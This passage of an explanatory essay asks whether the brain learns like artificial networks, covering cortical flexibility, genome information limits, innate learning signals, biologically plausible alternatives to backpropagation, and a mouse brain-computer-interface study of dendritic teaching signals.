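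They accept that the ferrets' auditory cortex guided visual behaviour, but describe it as simple signal detection, which any primary sensory area could do. Visual and auditory cortex have similar basic circuits. In both, input from the thalamus arrives in the fourth layer, excitatory loops amplify it, and inhibition sharpens it. Nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure, could have done the same. Their description slightly understates the ferrets' ability, because the animals could also tell stripe patterns apart, but no test showed that they used their new tuning for angles.

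The best-known human evidence comes from blind people, whose primary visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled their reading errors. Makin and Krakauer point out that the pulses did more harm there than over the touch area for the reading hand, which would be odd if visual cortex only helped with touch. The effects of such pulses also spread beyond the target, and later work found that they impaired blind people's processing of word meanings, so the reading errors may have had nothing to do with touch.

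The evidence is better for higher visual areas, but these seem to keep much the same function when the input comes from another sense. One area that responds when sighted people see body parts also responds when blind people feel the shape of a hand. Another, the "visual word form area", became active in sighted people who had learned to read Braille by touch.

Other evidence supports this conclusion. Some children born with dense cataracts could see something immediately after having them removed, even as late as age 12. They also saw the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal when they lie across converging tracks. Hearing or touch had clearly not taken over their visual cortex permanently. The children may have had some residual vision before surgery, but Makin and Krakauer also cite an experiment in which fish developed working visual circuits without any early neural activity.

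Unlike the ferrets, deaf cats have not had their brains surgically rewired. They are better than hearing cats at locating lights at the edge of their vision. Researchers removed this advantage by cooling an area that normally locates sounds, which switches it off temporarily. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on their vision. It seems that an area can take up a similar task for another sense, but that the primary auditory cortex does not process visual signals unless surgery redirects them there.

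Recovery from brain damage is weaker evidence for flexibility than it first appears. *How uniform is the neocortex?* mentions a man who lost the left half of his brain at age five and grew up with above-average intelligence, and infers that the right half took over the left half's functions. Makin and Krakauer reply that the right half already helps with language in most people, so it was building on an existing ability. They add that babies who have a stroke around the time of birth often have lifelong disabilities, which would be surprising if any region of infant cortex could take over any job.

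These arguments rule out a cortex in which any patch can learn anything. They are much weaker evidence against a shared learning mechanism, because Makin and Krakauer address what an area can become, and they accept that synapses change with experience everywhere. They prefer to explain the ferret results by saying that primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they get, which is a limited version of Mountcastle's idea.

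### Shared brain maps and inborn skills

*Neural Networks and Deep Learning* gives two main pieces of evidence that evolution wired specialised behaviours into particular brain regions. Different people's brains have the same functions in roughly the same places, and people everywhere make music, dance, and use verbs and pronouns. But a shared layout can have a simpler cause. A commenter on *How uniform is the neocortex?* suggested that the eyes and ears connect to fixed places, so early sensory processing develops there and more abstract processing develops next to it. The word form area shows that a function can have a common location without having evolved there. It is in about the same place in most readers, yet writing is only a few thousand years old, far too recent for evolution to have built an area for it.

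Infants' expectations about the world are harder to explain by learning alone. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen swinging backwards towards a box hidden behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped, as if they expected one solid object to block another. In 1998 Amanda Woodward had infants watch a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. Six-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached for the same toy in its new place, which suggests they saw the reach as having a goal.

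By five months, however, an infant has been awake for more than a thousand hours, which may be enough to learn that objects are solid. Critics of the screen experiment also suggested that infants simply prefer to watch the longer movement. Studies like these show that infants know some things early and without being taught, but they can't show that this knowledge is inborn unless researchers control what the infants have seen.

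Other animals give clearer examples of inborn behaviour. A foal can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms, and that animals learn fast because they are born with highly structured brains. This is persuasive for foals and spiders, but less so for programming or chess, which our evolutionary ancestors never did. Inborn behaviour also doesn't have to come from the cortex, since spiders don't have one. An animal could have many inborn skills and still have a general learning system in its cortex.

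### How much the genome can hold

The size of the genome puts a limit on how much evolution can specify in advance. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four "letters", which takes two bits to record:

$$3.1 \times 10^{9} \times 2 = 6.2 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bits} \approx 0.78\ \text{gigabytes}$$

For the brain's connections, 100 trillion is a common round figure. It is somewhat lower than the rough estimate given earlier for the cortex alone, but the difference doesn't matter here. If each synapse needed just one bit, the total would be:

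$$10^{14}\ \text{bits} \approx 12{,}500\ \text{gigabytes}$$

Storing one bit per synapse would take about 16,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. One bit is also far too low an estimate, because it could record only whether a synapse is strong or weak. Identifying which of the brain's 86 billion neurons a connection goes to takes 37 bits. A plain list of connections would need more than 460,000 gigabytes, and the genome also has to hold the instructions for building the rest of the body.

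Neural Networks and Deep Learning applies the same method to the difference between people and chimpanzees. Their genomes differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits (about 31 megabytes). If half of that concerns the brain, that half holds as much information as about 25 million words of English. So whatever makes human brains special must be encoded in a fairly small amount of genetic information, unless most of it was already in the ancestor we share with chimpanzees.

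The calculation rules out a genome that stores the brain's connections one by one, but not one that stores compact rules for generating them. Suppose the brain had 1,000 types of neuron, and the genome specified how likely each type was to connect to each other type. That table would have a million entries and, at one byte per entry, would take one megabyte. It could shape trillions of connections while leaving the details to chance and experience. The genome also has room for some exact wiring. A small circuit with 10,000 synapses, listed at 37 bits each, would need only about 46 kilobytes, so an inborn detector for faces or looming predators is possible.

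The calculation supports Cannell's view that the brain's prior is small compared with what it learns, but doesn't show that the prior is unimportant. Even a few bits can matter a lot. For example, the step size in backpropagation is a single number, and a network with a bad step size may learn nothing.

### Was evolution humanity's pretraining?

People learn from far less data than language models do. A common reply is that the comparison is unfair, because a model starts from random weights while a baby starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. On this view, evolution is like pretraining, and childhood is more like the short final stage of a model's training.

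Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that the genome is too small to hold the weights that pretraining produces. Even at one bit each, the larger DeepSeek model's 1.6 trillion weights would fill 200 gigabytes, about 260 times the capacity of the genome. (The podcast gives the genome as 3 gigabytes, its size at one byte per letter, but the conclusion is the same.) It suggests that evolution instead found good loss functions and good hyperparameters, the settings that a designer chooses before training starts. Each person would still have to do the equivalent of training the weights within their lifetime.

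Zador's "genomic bottleneck" is a middle position. In his view, evolution passes on wiring, but only in compressed form. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) treats this as two nested loops. In the inner loop, an animal learns during its life. In the outer loop, evolution changes the genome that sets up the animal's brain, favouring animals that are already capable at birth. Because the genome is so much smaller than the wiring it describes, the compression has to lose detail. The paper argues that this loss is useful because it leaves simple circuit patterns that the brain can reuse and adapt when the environment changes.

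A small inheritance like this can save a lot of learning. A learner who has to find the right rule among about a million equally likely ones needs about 20 yes-or-no observations, if each is chosen well enough to halve the possibilities. If ten bits of inherited information have already cut the list to about a thousand, ten observations are enough. Real experience is much more repetitive, so each inherited bit could save far more than one observation. The genome is therefore too small to hold a trained network, but it could still give people a large head start.

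A second reply in the podcast doesn't depend on the size of the genome. If pretraining only helped models catch up with evolution, a pretrained model should learn new skills about as easily as a person does. But AI developers pay large numbers of experts to produce examples for each skill, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. This counts against the pretraining argument, though not decisively, because the comparison mixes what evolution supplied with what an educated adult has learned over decades.

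### A learner with a built-in teacher

If evolution mainly supplied loss functions, the brain must have a way to produce them. Byrnes has proposed one, which the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains and defends in the magazine Asterisk. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem is mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum (part of the basal ganglia). It begins with little useful knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It is mostly hardwired and provides both reflexes and the signals that train the learning subsystem.

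The steering subsystem's signals can't reward only survival and reproduction, because an animal would die before it learned anything from them. Evolution instead built in many intermediate rewards, such as those for food, warmth, play, exploration and company. On this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other because their steering subsystems differ, even though their learning subsystems have much the same structure. The steering subsystem also has its own senses. The superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual area below the cortex, quickly detects movement, faces and threats, even before a young animal's cortex has learned to recognize faces.

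The hard part is explaining how fixed circuits could respond to ideas that a person learns. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire feels ashamed, but no inborn circuit can recognize a scientist. Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for laughter. It strengthens inputs that help the prediction and weakens those that don't. A baby laughs when something is slightly alarming but basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. As the child grows, the laughter assessor learns which more abstract situations lead to the same response, so eventually a joke can trigger laughter. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits.

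A few inborn signals like these could also explain some of what infants know, without assuming inborn concepts. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman built a computer model that started with a detector for one simple event, one thing making another move. The model used this detector to learn to recognise hands, since hands are usually what moves things. It then learned to tell where a person was looking, on the assumption that people tend to look at their hands. If infants learn in a similar way, an infant who expects a hand to have a goal may have been born with only a crude motion detector and an interest in faces.

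Marblestone's anatomical evidence comes from a 2023 study of the mouse brain, in which Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of its cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The theory predicts this because a general learner can reuse the same parts, while a hardwired teacher needs many specialised ones. But those regions also control breathing, temperature and other bodily functions, which might need many cell types anyway. Fruit flies provide more direct evidence. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's main learning centre, so even a tiny brain seems to have many teachers. Marblestone acknowledges that the theory is far from worked out, and thinks testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects.

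The genome could also easily hold the instructions for the training signals that the theory proposes. A thousand signals, with 10,000 bits of instructions for each, would take up 1.25 megabytes, less than 0.2% of the genome's capacity. This makes objectives a plausible explanation for how so little DNA could make so much difference, though it doesn't show that the theory is true.

The theory conflicts with Makin and Krakauer on one point. Marblestone compares the newborn cortex to an untrained network that could learn to drive a car or speak a language equally well, while Makin and Krakauer argue that cortical areas are never so interchangeable. The theory could still hold if genes set up a rough map of areas and their connections and learning supplied the detail. It would be much harder to defend if the cortex contained detailed knowledge that came from neither experience nor a training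 signal.

If evolution mainly contributed the objectives, some of the four versions of the claim could be true and others false. AI could have a learning rule very much like the brain's and still learn differently, because predicting the next token is one objective while the brain may have thousands. Marblestone takes roughly this view. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals. Byrnes accepts the same division of the brain but believes that language models also lack the cortex's learning algorithm. Researchers could test who is right by using backpropagation to train a network on objectives copied from the steering subsystem, with only as much experience as a child gets. If it learned about as well as a child, today's learning rules would probably be good enough. Nobody yet knows those objectives in enough detail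 to run the experiment.

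## Check whether brain circuits could compute what backpropagation computes

A teaching signal is useful only if it changes the right synapses. Artificial networks use backpropagation for this, but many neuroscientists have long doubted that brains could do the same. Francis Crick, an early doubter, argued in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that most neural networks of the time were unrealistic in important respects. Later researchers turned such objections into specific requirements, then tried to design circuits that meet them.

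### What a circuit would have to do

The feedback has to match the forward connections. In the two-weight chain, whatever carries the error back to the middle unit has to scale it by 0.8, the strength of the second weight. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, trace this objection, known as the weight transport problem, to Crick. According to Whittington and Bogacz, cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than by chance, but not always. Even when they do, nothing obvious makes the two strengths equal.

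A brain circuit would also have to represent whether each error is positive or negative. The output error in the chain is −0.6, but a neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and it can't switch between exciting and inhibiting its targets as the error changes sign, a restriction neuroscientists call Dale's law.

Backpropagation requires that activity and error signals not interfere with each other. A computer keeps them apart by sending activity forward in one pass and errors backward in another. Neurons in the cortex constantly receive signals from both lower and higher areas, so an error arriving from a higher area could change how they respond to what the animal is seeing.

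Finally, the two passes have to be coordinated in time. The error becomes available only after activity has crossed the network, and by then the neurons may already be responding to something else, as von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues point out in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026). The problem is worse in networks with memory, which engineers train by backpropagation through time. This method goes back over the network's past activity in reverse order to find which earlier moments contributed to the error.

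Another old objection, that neurons send spikes, is now much weaker. A spike is all or nothing, so it lacks the slope that backpropagation needs, but engineers can substitute a smooth curve during training. Al Mubasher and Awad cite a spiking network trained this way that scored 85.65% on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The network still learned through a form of backpropagation, so the result addresses only the objection about spikes.

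A brain could avoid most of these requirements by broadcasting a single signal, such as a change in dopamine, to every synapse. Whittington and Bogacz report that learning this way is slow and works poorly in large networks. Because every synapse influences the signal, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them, and the method is not much better than adjusting the weights one at a time. Most proposals therefore try to give each neuron its own teaching signal.

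### Feedback that does not copy the forward weights

The simplest answer to the weight transport problem is to ignore it and send the error back through a fixed random connection. If $b$ is the strength of that connection, the first weight changes by

$$\Delta w_1 = -\eta\, b\, e\, x$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $e$ is the output error. With $b$ at 0.3 instead of the correct 0.8, the estimated gradient is −0.18 instead of −0.48. The sign is right and the size is too small, so learning is slower. One step of size 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.18 to about 0.162, whereas backpropagation lowers it to about 0.149.

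If the random feedback is −0.3, the estimate is +0.18, and the first weight shrinks when it should grow. The chain still learns eventually. The first weight falls until it is negative, which makes the middle unit's activity negative. The second weight changes in proportion to that activity, so it starts to fall too. Once both weights are negative, their product is positive again. The loss rises to about 1, then comes close to zero after roughly 70 steps. By then the second weight is about −0.9, the same sign as the feedback.

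Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues discovered this effect and called it feedback alignment, because the forward weights adapt to the feedback. A real neuron couldn't do what the chain did, since its activity can't go below zero. But a large network has many middle units, and about half of them start with feedback of the right sign.

A variant called direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every layer. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, write the error for layer $l$ as

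$$\delta_l = (B_l\,\delta_L)\odot\sigma'(a_l)$$

Here $\delta_L$ is the list of output errors, $B_l$ is a fixed table of random numbers, and $\sigma'(a_l)$ is the slope of each unit's response, which multiplies the result unit by unit. Each layer can compute its error without waiting for the layer above it, so this variant also eases the timing problem. Neither version explains how neurons could send a negative error or keep errors separate from activity.

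The feedback connections can also learn. In the Kolen–Pollack method, the forward and feedback connections receive the same change at every step, and both also decay slightly. Because the changes are identical, only the decay affects the difference between the two strengths. If the strengths start at 0.8 and 0.3 and decay by 1% per step, the difference shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.025 after 300 steps. Neither update depends on the other connection's strength, though both require access to the same two signals.

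Target propagation sends back a desired activity instead of an error. Each layer learns an approximate inverse of the layer above and uses it to turn that layer's target into its own. In the chain, the second weight multiplies by 0.8, so the inverse multiplies by 1.25, and a desired output of 1 becomes a desired middle activity of 1.25. The middle unit's activity is 0.5, so the first weight changes in proportion to the difference, 0.75. A target can be positive even when the error is negative, which helps because neurons can't have negative firing rates.

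The problem with target propagation is that the less a connection matters, the larger its inverse. If the second weight were 0.08, the middle unit would hardly affect the output, so the true gradient for the first weight would be only about −0.077. But the inverse would be 12.5, which would give the middle unit a target of 12.5 and change the first weight enormously. Practical versions limit this by taking small steps toward the target.

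### Errors carried by separate neurons

Predictive coding gives the errors their own neurons. Each "value" neuron, which represents something about the input, has a partner that computes the difference between the value and what the layer below predicts it should be. (Here the layer below makes the prediction because the network is learning to produce an output. In models of perception, predictions usually come from above.) For the chain, the two errors are

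$$\varepsilon_h = h - w_1x, \qquad \varepsilon_y = y - w_2h$$

When the network is only making a prediction, both errors settle to zero and no weight changes. When a teacher fixes the output at 1, the middle unit shifts until its own error equals the output error times the second weight, which is the relation that backpropagation uses. In the chain it settles at about 0.793, with errors of 0.293 and 0.366. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error above it times the activity below it:

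$$\Delta w_1 \propto \varepsilon_h\,x \approx 0.29, \qquad \Delta w_2 \propto \varepsilon_y\,h \approx 0.29$$

Backpropagation's changes are proportional to 0.48 and 0.30, so the two directions differ by about 13 degrees. In this chain the angle shrinks toward zero as the output approaches the target. Predictive coding needs no signal to switch learning on or off, and it keeps errors separate from activity. But the feedback must still return at a strength of 0.8. Whittington and Bogacz add that the one-to-one pairing between value and error neurons has not been found in cortex. The extra neurons also slow the network, because activity has to cross 19 synapses instead of 9 to get through ten layers.

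The error neurons also need to signal negative numbers. Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, offer a solution that resembles the retina, where some cells respond to light getting brighter and others to it getting dimmer. In their design, one group of feedback neurons fires when a synapse should strengthen and another fires when it should weaken. The synapse changes by the difference between them:

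$$\Delta w = \eta\,x\,(\delta^{+} - \delta^{-}), \qquad \delta^{+},\delta^{-} \ge 0$$

For the original chain, the strengthening group would fire at 0.48 and the weakening group would stay silent. If the second weight is −0.8 and the target is 0.2, the weakening group would fire at 0.48 instead. Abel and Ullman prove that this gives exactly the backpropagation update if the forward and feedback weights match. Matching weights stay matched because they receive the same changes, but the proof doesn't cover how they came to match. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, their networks outperformed comparable ordinary networks. That may be partly because each unit becomes a pair, which gives the network more units.

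### Errors held in dendrites

Other models keep each neuron's error signal inside that neuron. Most excitatory cells in the cortex are pyramidal neurons, which have short basal dendrites near the cell body and a long apical dendrite that reaches toward the surface of the brain. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) describes evidence that basal dendrites mainly receive input from the senses and lower areas, while apical dendrites mainly receive feedback. Strong enough input to the apical dendrite sets off a calcium spike lasting tens to hundreds of milliseconds, which can make the cell fire a burst. A neuron could therefore process its ordinary input in its basal dendrites and its teaching signal in its apical dendrite.

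Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, built a network on this principle. Each apical dendrite receives excitation from the layer above and inhibition from nearby cells, and the inhibition learns to cancel the excitation. Suppose the middle unit of the chain works this way. While the network predicts, the output of 0.4 sends back 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32, and the inhibition subtracts 0.32. When a teacher then pushes the output up to 1, the feedback rises to 0.8 but the inhibition is still 0.32. The dendrite is left with 0.48, which is exactly the amount by which backpropagation says the middle unit's activity should be pushed up. The synapse from the input then changes by

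$$\Delta w_1 = \eta\,d\,x$$

where $d$ is what remains in the dendrite. A negative error is possible without negative firing, since inhibition can exceed excitation. There is also no need to tell the synapse when to learn, because the dendrite stays near zero until the teacher intervenes. The separation of error from activity is only partial, however. The dendritic signal also shifts the neuron's firing slightly, and this shift passes the error on to the layer below.

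Galloni and colleagues trained a three-layer network of this kind to classify handwritten digits, using separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons. They began with feedback weights that copied the forward ones, but the method still worked when the two started out different and learned separately. When the inhibition onto the dendrites came from cells with fixed random connections, it cancelled the feedback badly, so the weight changes lined up poorly with the gradient and the network classified digits poorly. The scheme therefore depends on the inhibition also being learned, and quickly enough to keep up with the other weight changes. A network with only Hebbian learning and no feedback also did poorly. Its middle neurons became selective, but many responded to the average image of a digit.

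Handwritten digits are too easy to show which of these rules is best. Whittington and Bogacz compared predictive coding with an earlier dendritic model and a model with two learning phases. All three misclassified no more than about 2 to 3% of digits.

### Errors spread over time

O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, thinks the cortex needs neither special error neurons nor separate compartments. In his scheme the error is the change in a neuron's activity between a prediction phase and an outcome phase. The simplest form of the rule is

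$$\Delta w_1 \propto x\,(h_{\text{outcome}} - h_{\text{prediction}})$$

Suppose the output of the chain feeds back to the middle unit through the true second weight, scaled by a small factor $g$. When the outcome arrives, the output rises from its predicted 0.4 to 1, so the middle unit's activity changes by $g \times 0.8 \times 0.6$, or $0.48g$. This change is proportional to the true gradient and has the sign that reduces the error. For $g = 0.1$ the exact change is 0.046 rather than 0.048, because the feedback also raises the prediction slightly, which leaves a smaller error. If the second weight is −0.8 and the target is 0.2, the middle unit's activity falls, so the first weight decreases, as it should.

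This solves the sign problem, since the activity can be positive in both phases. It also makes use of interference, because the change that feedback causes in the neuron's activity is the error. The scheme still needs feedback connections that roughly match the forward ones. Timing is the harder problem, because the synapse has to subtract the earlier activity from the later activity, not the reverse.

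O'Reilly's answer involves the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with much of the cortex. Its neurons receive many ordinary inputs from higher cortical areas, which together produce a prediction. They also receive a few very strong inputs from cells in lower areas that fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds. Each burst imposes the outcome on the pulvinar, which sends it back to the cortex, and a full cycle takes about 200 milliseconds. The synapse could subtract the prediction from the outcome using two competing enzymes that respond to calcium, one that strengthens the synapse and one that weakens it. If the strengthening enzyme reacts faster, the synapse should strengthen when activity is rising and weaken when it is falling. Jang and colleagues have since tested this prediction.

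This arrangement suits learning to predict the next moment of sight or sound, because that moment always arrives. It is less suited to learning from delayed feedback, as when a parent corrects a child several seconds later. For such delays, O'Reilly adds another mechanism, in which a burst of activity in a neuron's dendrites leaves a trace that lasts several seconds. He believes that this mechanism mainly adjusts the cortex's output neurons and that most of the slow learning happens through the prediction cycle.

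Von Hünerbein's group and O'Reilly draw opposite conclusions about anatomy. Von Hünerbein and colleagues argue that powerful learning that is fully local and has no phases requires separate dendritic compartments. O'Reilly accepts phases and thinks cortical neurons are too heavily interconnected to keep errors, predictions and outcomes in separate channels.

### How the rules perform on large tasks

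The most useful test is whether these rules still work in deep networks on hard problems. The table gives ImageNet results for rules that send an error back from the output. The first four rows come from Lin and colleagues, and Al Mubasher and Awad collected the others. Lin and colleagues' own method replaces each fixed random table with a small network that learns to imitate the layers above.

| Rule | Network | Accuracy | Backpropagation, same network |
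|---|---|---|---|
| Direct random feedback | ResNet-32 | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| Learned nonlinear feedback | ResNet-32 | 61.3% | 69.2% |
| Direct random feedback | Small vision transformer | 0.7% | 73.6% |
| Learned nonlinear feedback | Small vision transformer | 66.3% | 73.6% |
| Kolen–Pollack | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Weight Mirror | ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Product feedback alignment (best version) | ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 69.7% |

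The last three rules come within about a percentage point of backpropagation. All of them adjust the feedback path until it roughly matches the forward weights, so weight transport no longer looks like a serious obstacle. But they keep much of the rest of backpropagation. Signed errors still travel back layer by layer, and the network stores its forward activity until they arrive. These results show that a network can learn without copied weights, but not that it can meet all four requirements at once.

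Lin and colleagues' results also depend on backpropagation more than they appear to. They divided each ImageNet network into three blocks, used ordinary gradients inside each block, and trained the small imitating networks by gradient descent. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, ResNet-32 scored 68.0% with backpropagation. With their method, it scored 55.4% with four blocks and 50.5% with sixteen, so accuracy fell as the new rule was used for more of the credit assignment.

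Rules that send no error back through the network do much worse. One of them, Forward-Forward, which Hinton proposed in 2022, trains each layer separately to respond differently to real and false examples. The first version to work on ImageNet reached 26.2% accuracy, while a standard network trained by backpropagation gets about 76%. A local rule inspired by dendrites is competitive on small image sets, but nobody has shown it working on full ImageNet. Predictive coding does send errors between layers, and it has come close to backpropagation in networks of about 15 layers on Tiny ImageNet. Al Mubasher and Awad cite a version that matches backpropagation on small images but uses around 100 times as much computation.

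None of these alternatives has trained a language model on the scale of GPT. Language also requires a network to connect an error to something that happened much earlier, and Al Mubasher and Awad think this is where the alternatives lag furthest behind. They describe e-prop, a method in which each synapse keeps a fading record of recent activity and combines it with a teaching signal for its neuron. Networks trained with it learned to recognise speech sounds and play two Atari games, but not as well as networks trained with backpropagation through time.

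*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in training a brain-inspired language model without backpropagation through time. The model's loss on English text was between about 0.75 and 1.05, compared with about 0.65 for an English-only model trained the usual way. This means it typically gave the correct next symbol a probability of 35% to 47%, rather than about 52%. It kept some ability to model language but could no longer match concepts between languages when translating. The researchers hadn't adapted the design to this kind of training, so better results may be possible.

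### Does the cortex have to approximate backpropagation?

O'Reilly argues from this record that any account of how the cortex learns must involve a method known to scale to human-level intelligence, and that only backpropagation qualifies. He calls this "essentially an open-and-shut case". He concludes that the cortex must approximate backpropagation and that the remaining question is how. He considers his own scheme the only one that also fits the known circuits and chemistry.

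But a rule that approximates backpropagation doesn't necessarily scale as well. Random feedback also approximates backpropagation well enough to learn handwritten digits, but it performs far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. The models that have scaled use exact gradients, or something very close to them. O'Reilly's evidence for his own scheme is a set of simulations in which spiking neurons learn a range of cognitive tasks, a much easier test than the one he sets for rival schemes.

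The cortex might also use a rule that nobody has invented yet, the possibility Byrnes takes most seriously. O'Reilly acknowledges it, but thinks it increasingly unlikely because researchers have searched so hard for alternatives. But not every idea has had an equal chance. Al Mubasher and Awad point to the "hardware lottery", the tendency of ideas to succeed when they suit the available computers. Graphics chips are built to multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of what backpropagation does. A rule in which trillions of synapses each make small adjustments at their own pace would run badly on these chips, even if it worked well in a brain.

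Hinton has suggested that GPT-4 may have a better learning algorithm than people. If backpropagation is the better algorithm, its success is no reason to expect the brain to use it. The cortex might manage with a cruder rule because it has so many more connections than GPT-4. Backpropagation could also be better at storing huge amounts of information but worse at learning from a few examples.

The strength of O'Reilly's inference depends on what "approximate" means. If any change that reduces error counts, he is almost certainly right, but nearly every other account of learning would also qualify, because successful learning reduces error by definition, as Galloni and colleagues note. The success of artificial networks can't show that the cortex meets a stricter standard. Their record is better evidence against simple Hebbian learning and a single broadcast signal, because both have failed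 in simulations for reasons that would also apply to a brain.

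## Look for error signals in real brains

Only recordings can show whether a brain uses anything like a learning rule that works in simulation. The most direct approach is to look for the teaching signal. If the cortex assigns credit roughly as backpropagation does, a neuron whose activity helps performance should receive a different signal from one whose activity hurts it.

Researchers could record a teaching signal in the brain and have no way to recognise it, because nobody knows which neurons are helping with the task. In an account from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the neuroscientist Valerio Francioni gives the example of recording someone's brain while they learn the piano. The recording would show activity changing as the playing improved, but not which neurons to turn up or down to make the person play better.

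### Neurons with a known job

A brain-computer interface solves this problem because the experimenter decides how each neuron's activity affects the task. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used one to look for teaching signals in six mice. The figures below are from the January 2025 preprint; Nature published the final version in February 2026.

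The team engineered neurons to glow when calcium entered them, which happens when they are active, and watched them through a microscope. In each mouse, they picked eight or ten pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, and split them at random into two equal groups, "P+" and "P−". Activity in the P+ neurons rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the P− neurons rotated it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got a drop of sugar water.

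The computer set the angle from the difference between the two groups' average activity. With five neurons in each group, the control signal is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i \in P+} a_i \;-\; \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{j \in P-} a_j$$

where each $a$ is one neuron's activity. Each of these neurons is like the middle unit of the two-weight chain, and the computer supplies the second weight, which is 0.2 for a P+ neuron and −0.2 for a P− neuron. Suppose the signal is 0.1 and the target is 0.4, so the error is −0.3. Backpropagation would then push each P+ neuron's activity up by an amount proportional to 0.06 and each P− neuron's down by the same amount. A single broadcast signal would be the same for all ten.

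The team set the target so that a mouse's ordinary activity would reach it in about half of trials. The mice succeeded in 63% of trials over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. They improved mainly by reducing the activity of the P− neurons, while the P+ neurons stayed about as active as before.

### Opposite signals in the two groups

Several models of learning in the cortex predict that teaching signals arrive at the apical dendrite, far from the cell body. Francioni and colleagues imaged each neuron near the cell body and high up the dendrite. The two places were nearly always active at the same time, so the team compared the sizes of the events. For each neuron, they fitted a line predicting the size of the dendritic event from the size of the event near the cell body. If the line predicted 1.0 and the dendrite showed 1.3, the difference, or residual, was +0.3. A positive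 residual suggests extra input to the dendrite. As a check, the team anaesthetised mice, which should weaken input from higher brain areas, and the residuals fell.

The residuals contained some information about the outcome of each trial. A simple classifier could tell rewarded trials from unrewarded ones 63% of the time using residuals from the two seconds after the outcome, compared with 52% when the researchers shuffled the labels. It was right 57% of the time using the two seconds before the outcome, compared with 49% for shuffled labels. These accuracies are modest and aren't by themselves evidence of a teaching signal. The striped pattern is closer to the target just before a success than just before a failure, so the dendrites might have been responding only to what the mouse saw.

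The comparison between the two groups is much better evidence, because both groups were in the same mouse, looking at the same screen. The team divided the task into two-second periods and compared those in which the error was falling with those in which it was rising. These were the average residuals, in standard deviations:

| Group | Error falling | Error rising |
|---|---|---|
| P+ neurons | 0.005 | −0.10 |
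| P− neurons | −0.14 | 0.05 |

When the error was falling, the dendrites of P+ neurons were relatively more active and those of P− neurons relatively less active. When the error was rising, the pattern reversed. A broadcast signal would have shifted activity in both groups in the same direction. The shifts were small, but the two groups shifted in opposite directions in all six mice.

An alternative explanation is that cause and effect are reversed, and extra input to a P+ neuron's dendrite makes the neuron fire more, which reduces the error. The dendritic activity would then be part of performing the task and needn't teach the neuron anything. But the pattern remained when the team repeated the analysis using only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both kinds of period. The direction of the signals also predicted how the neurons' activity changed over the days of training,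 as a teaching signal should. Even so, Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say how much of the signal changes synapses and how much is moment-to-moment processing.

Francioni's team could test this further by swapping the two groups of cells halfway through training. A real teaching signal should swap too, while a fixed property of the cells should stay where it was. *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* describes an experiment with a similar switch, in which a single neuron in a mouse's motor cortex moved a reward port towards the mouse's mouth, and the researchers chose a new neuron at the start of each session.

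### What happened when the dendrites were inhibited

To test whether mice need these signals to learn, the team used light in a second set of mice to switch on a type of inhibitory neuron near the brain's surface that suppresses activity in apical dendrites. With the light on, the opposite signals disappeared and the classifier could no longer distinguish success from failure. The mice also failed to learn, succeeding in 56% of trials in the later days of training, which was not reliably above chance. Mice without the light succeeded in 80%.

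This suggests that learning depends on the dendrites, but besides removing a teaching signal, the light cut the rate of activity near the cell bodies by almost 80%. The team allowed for this by measuring each mouse's ordinary activity with the light on and setting the target from that, so the task was not harder from the start. But nearly silent neurons have less activity to learn from, and this alone might slow learning. A cleaner test would scramble the signals between the two groups while leaving the neurons' overall activity unchanged.

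### How far this is from backpropagation

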